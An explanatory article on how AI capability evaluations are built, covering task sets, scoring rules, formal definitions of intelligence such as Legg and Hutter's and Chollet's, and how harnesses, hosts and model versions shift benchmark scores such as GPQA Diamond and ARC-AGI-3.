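# How AI capability evaluations are designed: the choice of subjects, tasks and scoring protocols

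## What does an AI capability evaluation consist of?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, records its behaviour and scores it, usually as the percentage of tasks it got right. Developers and regulators use these scores to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to decide whether it could take over a piece of work. The two groups want to know different things, but both call the exercise a "capability evaluation", as Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) observe in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a survey of more than 125 papers.

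The term "capability evaluation" doesn't cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, or human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a job with AI help than without it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, separates both from capability tests in its *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

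A capability evaluation has three parts. The subject is the system under test, which includes a model and everything that acts with it during the test. The task set is the set of problems given to the subject, along with the weight of each problem. The scoring protocol is the set of rules that turn the subject's behaviour into the reported number, including how to grade each answer and how to combine the grades.

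### A question set put to three models

GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a capability evaluation gets. It consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. The model has to answer each one with a letter from A to D. In one question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. The energy of a state that lasts only 10⁻⁹ seconds is uncertain by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is large enough.

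In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 65.2% of the questions right, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 71.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 92.9%. These results come from Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in an open-source library of ready-made tests. Newer models get nearly all the questions right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

The subject of an evaluation is a model together with its settings, so the model's name alone doesn't fully identify it. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes to complete the test, while GPT-5.1 took about two. Some of that gap may be due to server speed, but much of it is probably due to reasoning, since current models can write long working notes before they answer and the evaluator can often set how long. Treating 65.2% as the best GPT-5.1 could do assumes that the settings suited it. Artificial Analysis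 lists GPT-6 Astra as two separate subjects, at different levels of reasoning effort, with scores of 96.3% and 96.1%.

The task set is the 198 questions, all weighted equally. A set this small can't reliably separate models with close scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.1 by 6.5 points, or 13 questions. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move a score, was 3.4 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.2 for Claude. If the two errors are independent, the gap is only about 1.4 times its own standard error, which is too small to say confidently which model is better at questions like these. Gemini's lead is clearer.

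Under the scoring protocol, an answer gets 1 if its letter matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average. Evaluators must also decide how to score a model that picks the right option but ignores the required format, and whether an unfinished question counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro finished 197 of the 198 questions, so the second decision changes its score by at most half a percentage point. Evaluators also choose how many times to ask each question. The software's default is four, but the published results come from a single pass.

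These choices appear to matter little for GPQA Diamond. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from Epoch AI, which runs many such tests, compares four popular software packages for running it. Each words the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, gpt-oss, the average score moved between 74% and 80%. But repeated runs of a single unchanged set-up varied over about the same range, so the differences could easily be noise. Such choices have little room to affect scores on a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, but they have far more in most of the evaluations that now inform decisions about AI.

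### The same parts in symbols

*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), a paper largely superseded by a journal article of the same year, gives these parts a compact notation. π is the system under test, and Ω is the set of all systems that the evaluation might have to deal with. M is the set of tasks, μ is any one task in it, and p(μ) is the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. R(π, μ) is the result that system π obtains on task μ. Because a system may do better on one try than on the next, the paper uses the expected result, E[R(π, μ)], which is the average over many tries. Φ is the aggregation rule, which combines the results on all the tasks into one number.

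An evaluation consists of a subject π, a task set made up of M and p, and a scoring protocol made up of R and Φ. For GPQA Diamond, M holds 198 questions and p assigns 1/198 to each. R is 1 for a correct letter and 0 otherwise, and Φ is the average.

Hernández-Orallo gives three common choices of Φ:

- Worst case: Φmin(π, M) = the smallest E[R(π, μ)] over all μ in M.
- Best case: Φmax(π, M) = the largest E[R(π, μ)] over all μ in M.
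- Average case: Φ(π, M, p) = the sum of p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)] over all μ in M.

Three imaginary systems show how much hangs on the choice. Each has taken the same three tasks, and the grades are final.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Best case | Average, half the weight on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.63** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
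| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** | 0.6 | **0.60** |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.55 |

A has the highest average, B the best worst case and C the best single result. Only Φ changes between those columns; the systems, the tasks and the grading of each attempt stay the same.

In the last column, Φ is again the plain average, but p, which is part of the task set, changes. With half the weight on task 3, B comes first and A drops to last. If tasks 1 and 2 share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once task 3 carries more than three eighths of the total, only slightly above the one third it has under equal weights. If task 1 carries 60% and the others 20% each, C comes first with 0.76 to A's 0.74. The average is therefore not a neutral choice, since it can put any of the three first depending on the task weights.

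The worst-case and best-case formulas use the tasks in M but not the weights p. Adding a task can lower a system's worst case but never raise it, and can raise its best case but never lower it. Hernández-Orallo adds that scientists who pick the test problems for their own method may report an average that is closer to a best case, because they have already selected problems that favour the method.

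The right Φ depends on what the number is for. The International Network advises using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. By that advice, someone choosing a system for routine office work might choose A, while someone who needs to avoid very poor performance on any single task should choose B. R must also be on a comparable scale across tasks before anyone adds up the results. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second task's score effectively determines the average. Normalisation addresses this problem.

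### Choices that fit more than one part

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) divides the same choices differently, under seven headings: the evaluation target (which capability to test and why), the task, the evaluated subject, the system inputs, the evaluation instance (who or what judges the output, and by which criteria), the measurement, and the analysis of results. It also separates two roles that people often confuse. Annotators write the correct answers before the test, and evaluators judge the system's output after it. GPQA Diamond needs only annotators, while a test of poetry needs evaluators.

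Burden and colleagues instead set out to map the field. They tagged each paper in their survey along a list of dimensions, several of which cover different parts of scoring. "Reference" records what the grader compares an output with: an objective answer, a rubric, someone's subjective judgement or nothing. "Distribution summarisation" is close to Φ, and can be an aggregate such as the mean, an extreme, a function (such as success as a function of difficulty) or manual inspection. From the tags they identified six "paradigms", families of studies with similar aims and methods. The largest is benchmarking, with 57% of the papers. The smallest contains four papers that measure the impact of AI systems in real use.

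The word "protocol" has different meanings in this literature. Burden and colleagues use it for the way tasks reach the subject, for instance as a fixed list or as questions that adapt to earlier answers. The International Network uses it for the entire procedure, from selecting items to grading. A scoring protocol, as defined above, is narrower than that and covers only what happens once there is behaviour to grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency, avoids the ambiguity by dividing the work into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

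Much of the disagreement is only about labels, but some choices really do sit on a border:

| Choice | Carro and colleagues | Epoch AI | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | system inputs | benchmark setup | task settings |
| Tools the model may use | evaluated subject | benchmark setup | task settings |
| Temperature | evaluated subject | benchmark setup | inference settings |
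| Company that hosts the model | evaluated subject | model access | inference settings |
| Model that grades the answers | evaluation instance | benchmark setup | scoring settings |

The most contested case is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, gives it tools and passes on its actions. Epoch AI counts it as part of the benchmark, while Carro and colleagues put the tools it supplies under the subject. Both make sense, because a test of a commercial coding agent treats model and harness as one product, while a comparison of ten models through one common harness treats the harness as part of the test conditions. The definition above counts it as part of the subject, which has the practical advantage that a model's score has to be reported together with the software that helped to produce it.

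The International Network distinguishes between grading models' output and producing it, which works well under all of these schemes. Evaluators should grade every model's output by the same criteria and with the same graders, but they have more flexibility in how they get the models to produce it. If the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits one model but hinders another is a poor test of the second, so different prompts may be fairer.

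### Judges, benchmarks and contests

A question set is only one way to obtain R. If a program is simple enough, an analyst can work out how it will perform by reading the code, without running a test. Hernández-Orallo calls this white-box evaluation. Modern AI systems are too complex for that, so evaluators observe their behaviour, and he sorts the ways of doing so into three kinds.

In human discrimination, people judge the system or compare it with people. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. At an event in London in 2014, the organisers set the pass mark at fooling more than 30% of the judges in five-minute conversations. A chatbot called Eugene fooled 10 of 30 judges (33%), and the organisers announced a milestone in history. With one fewer, it would have failed. BotPrize, a contest for computer-controlled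 players that try to pass as human in a shooting game, has changed its scoring protocol. At first the judges were fellow players, who marked opponents as human or not while trying to stay alive in the game. Critics argued that spectators would judge better because they could give the task their full attention, and in 2014 the organisers added a panel of them. This changed R without requiring any change to the bots or the game.

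Problem benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, are collections of tasks with a way to grade them. Their main weakness is that people can prepare for them. The extreme case is what Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch", a program that recognises which known problem it is facing and plays back a stored solution. He advises publishing R and Φ, so that everyone knows the rules, and keeping M and p secret. He also criticises machine-learning researchers for often testing a method on 20 datasets with ten repetitions each, which is easier than finding new problems. He argues that 200 datasets with one repetition each would have told them more for the same number of runs.

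In peer confrontation, systems compete against each other, as in chess. The subjects also serve as tasks, because each task is to beat a particular opponent. In a league of ten programs, each program faces nine tasks, which are the other members of Ω. Adding a weak program raises the others' average scores, even though they play no better. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, reduce this dependence on the choice of opponents but don't remove it.

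### Performance and ability

All the numbers so far describe performance, meaning how well a system did on certain tasks. People usually want to know about an ability, which Hernández-Orallo defines as a property that lets its owner do well across a range of tasks. An ability is a construct, so evaluators have to infer it because they can't observe it directly. He calls the evaluation of performance "task-oriented" and the evaluation of abilities "ability-oriented".

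*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to explain the difference between performance and capability. A performance-oriented report gives the share of mazes that a system solved, while a capability-oriented report might give the largest maze it can reliably solve. A system that solves every maze up to 20 squares across and none larger would score 80% on a test where 80% of the mazes are that small, and 20% on a test where 20% are. Its limit is 20 squares on both tests. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, ability, unlike performance, should not depend on p, the distribution of tasks. This independence is the main attraction of measuring abilities.

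This approach requires the evaluator to know what makes a task hard. Size is an obvious candidate for mazes, but the corresponding scale for graduate chemistry is much less clear. This may be why the approach is still uncommon. Burden and colleagues class 12% of the papers they reviewed as construct-oriented.

The entry on AI model evaluation in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a model can do mathematics by giving it 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers. A model may succeed at a test through statistical shortcuts without having the ability, or it may have the ability and fail because of some incidental demand of the test. The researcher must also choose a metric, and could report the share of exact answers or the average size of the error. A model that is always slightly off would do very badly on the first metric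 and quite well on the second.

One example of performance without ability is a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. It averaged 96 over twelve tests, where the human average is around 100. It recognised the types of question they had prepared it for, and they said it was not intelligent. IQ tests work tolerably well on people because people who do well on such puzzles tend to do well at much else. That need not hold for a machine. The same test can therefore support an inference about one member of Ω but not about another, which is why Hernández-Orallo wants evaluators to specify Ω first.

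He thinks the difference between a task and an ability is one of degree. As the class of tasks widens from one maze to all mazes, and then to navigation in general, a task gradually becomes an ability. General intelligence is the widest case and would cover every cognitive task. If M includes every task, the average depends on how p weights them, and theories of universal intelligence are attempts to derive that weighting from mathematics.

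## Can a formal definition of intelligence settle the choices?

A mathematical definition of intelligence could, in principle, determine which tasks an evaluator should use, how much each should count and how to combine the results. The best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), condenses the informal definitions of psychologists and AI researchers into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns it into a formula. The formula settles more of these choices than any ordinary benchmark does, but it leaves open how much each task counts.

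### Universal intelligence

The subject in this definition is an agent, anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pushing buttons. A task is an environment, which in each cycle sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

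The task set contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, so it corresponds to E[R(π, μ)] in Hernández-Orallo's notation. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight p(μ). K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is about a thousandth at 10 bits and about a millionth at 20 bits.

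Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

The formula also favors agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

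The interaction never ends, so without a limit on rewards, a good agent and a mediocre one could both collect infinite reward, and the formula could not rank them. Legg and Hutter therefore include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This limit also stops an environment with very large rewards from outweighing the others.

The limit also affects, less obviously, how much early reward counts relative to late reward. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent leads in total reward by about 90 to 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

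The usual solution is to discount rewards, multiplying the reward in cycle i by γ^i for some γ below 1. With scores rescaled so that a perfect agent gets 1, the quick agent scores 0.90 and the explorer 0.21 at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.999 the explorer scores 0.94 and the quick agent 0.90. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition that varies with a free parameter, so they dropped discounting and relied on the limit. But an environment that can give only 1 in total reward must give more in some cycles than in others, so each environment now has its own balance between early and late reward. Which balance dominates depends on the environments' weights, so the choice is now part of the task set instead of the scoring protocol.

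### Whoever picks the machine picks the weights

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, which the formula doesn't show. More exactly, they depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one they use to measure K the reference machine. In a language built around lists, environments made of lists have short programs and so get more weight.

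Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the card game, and agent B does the reverse. On machine U, the maze has complexity 1 and the card game has complexity 2. On machine U′, the complexities are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
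| U | 1/2 | 1/4 | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| U′ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | **0.50** |

The agents and environments behave identically in both rows. Real environments would have much higher complexities, but adding the same number of bits to both would not change the ranking.

Legg and Hutter knew of this dependence. They pointed out that any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines can raise K by no more than the length of that program. A few dozen bits hardly affect the measured complexity of a long string, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a translation program of only 10 bits allows a thousandfold change. They accepted that the order of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

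Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Using a version of the measure that includes discounting, they proved that a suitable reference machine can give even AIXI a score near zero. For an AIXI that is optimal for some ordinary machine, there is an environment that gives no reward forever after that AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the task set, and some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

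The same method can give almost any agent a nearly perfect score. For example, an environment can behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, and give zero reward forever once it acts. With enough weight on that environment, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but it is difficult to give a rule that excludes them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. An evaluator could instead require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the rule may not exclude much. A rigged machine that leaves a thousandth of the weight to the ordinary environments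 needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary program. A sensible machine might rank agents reasonably, but the formula can't identify which machines are sensible, so the evaluator still has to judge which tasks matter.

### Why equal weights are no way out

An evaluator cannot avoid that judgement by weighting infinitely many environments equally, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Equal weighting is possible with a finite set of tasks, but the no-free-lunch theorems show a problem with it. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the original theorem in the 1990s for search problems, in which a method looks for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, every method that never tries the same point twice performs the same, so a method that climbs towards higher values does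 no better than one that descends.

For example, two boxes that each contain either a prize or nothing have four possible arrangements. One method opens the left box first and another opens the right box first. If all four arrangements are equally likely, each method finds a prize on its first try in two of the four. If a prize only on the left is more likely than a prize only on the right, the left-first method is better.

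The theorem holds exactly when any two functions that take the same values equally often, only in different places, are equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) credits this condition to Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. In the example, the two one-prize arrangements must therefore have the same probability. The probabilities of "both full" and "both empty" can be anything, because the order of opening makes no difference in those cases.

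Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, argue that the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. For instance, a map of altitudes no longer looks like a landscape once its points are shuffled, so shuffled maps are much less likely to come up than real ones.

Some critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that it doesn't apply, because their weights aren't uniform. Everitt and colleagues proved for search problems that weights based on Kolmogorov complexity violate the theorem's condition once the search space is large enough. With one prize among a million boxes, "the first box" has a short description, while a typical box number takes about 20 bits, so a prize in the first box gets more weight. Methods can therefore differ in their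 average performance.

They also found that the advantage is limited. The expected number of tries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of boxes for any method. Problems with a single hidden prize are very hard to search, and because they are easy to describe, they keep enough weight to slow every method. The constants of proportionality may be tiny, so good and bad methods can still perform very differently in practice.

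The theorems show that if a task set is broad enough to satisfy the condition, weighting all tasks equally gives every search method the same score. An evaluator who wants to rank general-purpose methods therefore can't be neutral among tasks and has to decide which ones count for more.

### From definition to test

Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with mathematical randomness, which also has a precise definition that no finite set of tests can fully check. In practice, they suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

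Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating K by generating test environments from random programs. When a computer writes programs by choosing symbols at random, short programs turn up more often than long ones, in about the proportions the formula requires. The evaluator can therefore run an agent in thousands of these environments and take a plain average of its scores. Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

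For the reference machine they chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. They then had to make several decisions on which the original formula is silent or says something different:

- They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, since they couldn't know whether it would ever finish.
- They discarded programs that lacked a command to read the agent's actions or to write an output.
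- They dropped the limit on total reward, because they couldn't check whether a program respected it. Instead, each reward ran from −100 to +100 over an episode of fixed length, with no discounting.
- They ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent. Random acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward that followed each action and usually repeats the action with the highest average. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation, and HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked from lowest score to highest were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI.

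In shorter episodes MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the other agents kept their order. It seems to learn slowly but end up with the best model. This repeats the comparison between the quick agent and the explorer, and here the length of the episode determines which one scores higher.

The ranking also held, with qualitatively the same results, when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols the machine could use from 2 to 20 and when they swapped the positions of reward and observation in the output. But Legg and Veness made only minor modifications to one machine and didn't try a second, and they describe the result as a single data point.

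They judged that the test worked because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. That is a reasonable check on a new test, but if people accept a reference machine because it produces the ranking they expected, the measure gives them little independent reason to believe that ranking.

### Counting wins instead of adding rewards

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) does not use a weighted sum. Alexander objects that Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine and that simple environments determine almost all of it. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they contribute almost nothing to the total.

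Alexander's alternative treats a comparison between two agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin, so an advantage of 10,000 counts the same as an advantage of 0.00001. He argues that the size of a reward is arbitrary, because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

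The election needs a rule that says which sets of environments are enough to win. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a collection of "winning" sets with four properties:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets wins.
- For every set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does.

The overlap property keeps the ranking consistent. If A beats B on one winning set, and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is itself a winning set. Simple majority rule lacks this property. With three environments, the first two form a majority and so do the last two, but their overlap is a single environment, which is not a majority.

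When there are only finitely many environments, the four properties can hold only if one environment decides every comparison by itself. This is a form of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of elections. A benchmark has finitely many tasks, so any voting rule for benchmarks has to give up at least one of these properties. With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters that give no single environment this power, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one.

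The approach does settle some comparisons. If A beats B in all but a finite number of environments, then A wins under every ultrafilter of this kind. But if A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones, A wins under some ultrafilters and B under others. The outcome then depends on the choice of ultrafilter, just as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of machine.

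Alexander considers this a strength. He thinks a definition should leave unavoidable arbitrary choices, such as how to weigh early against late reward, as an open parameter instead of building them in. This lets him prove theorems that hold whichever ultrafilter is used. One of them concerns a simple kind of team, which acts as one member or the other depending on the first observation. If each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart in another, the first team is more intelligent too. That is useful for reasoning about intelligence in general, but as Alexander says, it isn't a way to test actual systems.

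### Efficiency instead of reward

None of these proposals takes humans as the standard, and it isn't clear how well humans would do under them. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might outscore people, since the human brain is so specialised. Legg and Veness mention a related test, built from small environments with random structure, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. They suspect that such environments suit algorithms better.

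In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concludes that a universal scale is the wrong goal. He argues that human intelligence is broad but still specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. He therefore thinks that measuring intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that for now these have to be the tasks that matter to humans.

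He also objects to scoring skill, because developers can reach any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a new one. He defines a system's intelligence instead as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Suppose two systems with the same priors reach the same standard at a new game, one after 1,000 rounds of practice and the other after 10 million. By his definition, the first is more intelligent.

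Chollet's formal model separates learning from testing. In the training phase, the system practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can now do. In the evaluation phase, only that program is tested on new situations, and skill is defined as its average score.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the situations in the evaluation go beyond those in training. It compares the shortest program that would succeed in the evaluation with the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. If the evaluation program takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 20 given the training program, the difficulty is 20/100, or 0.2. A difficulty of 0 means the training program already provides everything needed to succeed in the evaluation.

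Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward. The two definitions differ on knowledge a system has from the start. Legg and Hutter say that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments. For Chollet, such a table would show only that its maker had prepared for the test.

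Chollet's definition requires even more decisions in advance than theirs. The evaluator must choose the scope of tasks, the value of each level of skill at each task, and the skill threshold for solving it. Chollet calls the values and thresholds subjective. Because he measures difficulty by the length of the shortest program, he also has to assume a fixed universal machine, and his quantities are uncomputable for the same reason that K is. He presents his definition as a useful one for building tests, not as the "one true" definition.

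The evaluator must also state which priors the test assumes. Chollet proposes four that developmental psychologists believe humans are born with: knowledge of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the ancestor of the current benchmark ARC-AGI-3, around these priors. He writes that systems with more extensive priors shouldn't take such a test. Under a strict reading, that would exclude today's language models, which have already been trained on a large share of what people have written.

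## What exactly is the system being tested?

Language models are nevertheless tested on ARC-AGI-3, and their results show that a model's name is not enough to identify the system being tested. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, published two best scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The set of games and the scoring formula were the same for both. The main difference was the harness, the software around the model. Because the harness is part of the subject, the two scores belong to different subjects.

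To identify a subject, an evaluator has to state the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how much it reasoned before answering, which company's servers it ran on, which harness and tools it had, and how much text, time or money it could use.

### Versions, safeguards and servers

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers save many checkpoints and may give several the same name. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, but OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues,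 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

Safeguards can change a model's score without changing its capabilities. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or put a filter in front of it. If the model refuses to write an attack program during a security test, the evaluator records a failure, but that failure doesn't show whether the model could have written the program. The evaluator needs a version without safeguards to find out what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting round the filter, but should leave the safeguards on to find out what ordinary customers can do with the product.

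Most evaluators reach a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a company's servers. Several companies may host the same open model, and they don't all host it equally well. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else constant, and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off early. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. When Epoch AI called gpt-oss 120B on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the service didn't receive the reasoning setting, so the runs labelled "low", "medium" and "high" all tested the same configuration and scored equally well.

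Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, a penalty it normally avoids in its published results. Part of the difference in scores between hosts therefore comes from unreliable service rather than worse answers, but an evaluator who doesn't look into the errors will still get the lower score. The problem is worse for newer models, because hosts take time to fix the bugs that come with a release, and evaluators most want results right after a release.

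The type of API can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differ by 23 percentage points between its own API and the generic format that most hosts support. OpenAI reports that its newer API raises scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the wording of the prompt, which made no clear difference in Epoch AI's test on GPQA Diamond. When an agent has to fix real software bugs, as in SWE-bench Verified, the harness supplies the prompt and determines which tools the model has and what information it receives after using them. Changing the harness on that benchmark moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, presumably in percentage points.

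### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the player has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a sequence of actions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A game can take hundreds of moves, and a model retains nothing from one request to the next unless something stores it. The harness therefore determines which earlier moves and thoughts the model has access to.

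ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI designed these two features, but ARC Prize ran the tests. The scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

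| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | **99.9%** | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

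The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the adapter adds between 36 points (at max) and 80 points (at low). The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels in the Standard harness and by only 3 in the adapter. An evaluator who used only one harness could conclude that effort matters a great deal for this model or hardly at all, depending on which harness they used.

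ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little. It's also hard to say whether Astra really plays worse with a little reasoning than with none, as the Standard column suggests.

The adapter scored higher and was also cheaper at every level. In the cases that both harnesses solved, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the Standard harness, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning at all, probably because a player that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. All twelve of these runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's policy.

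OpenAI had raised the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with less and less of the history available.

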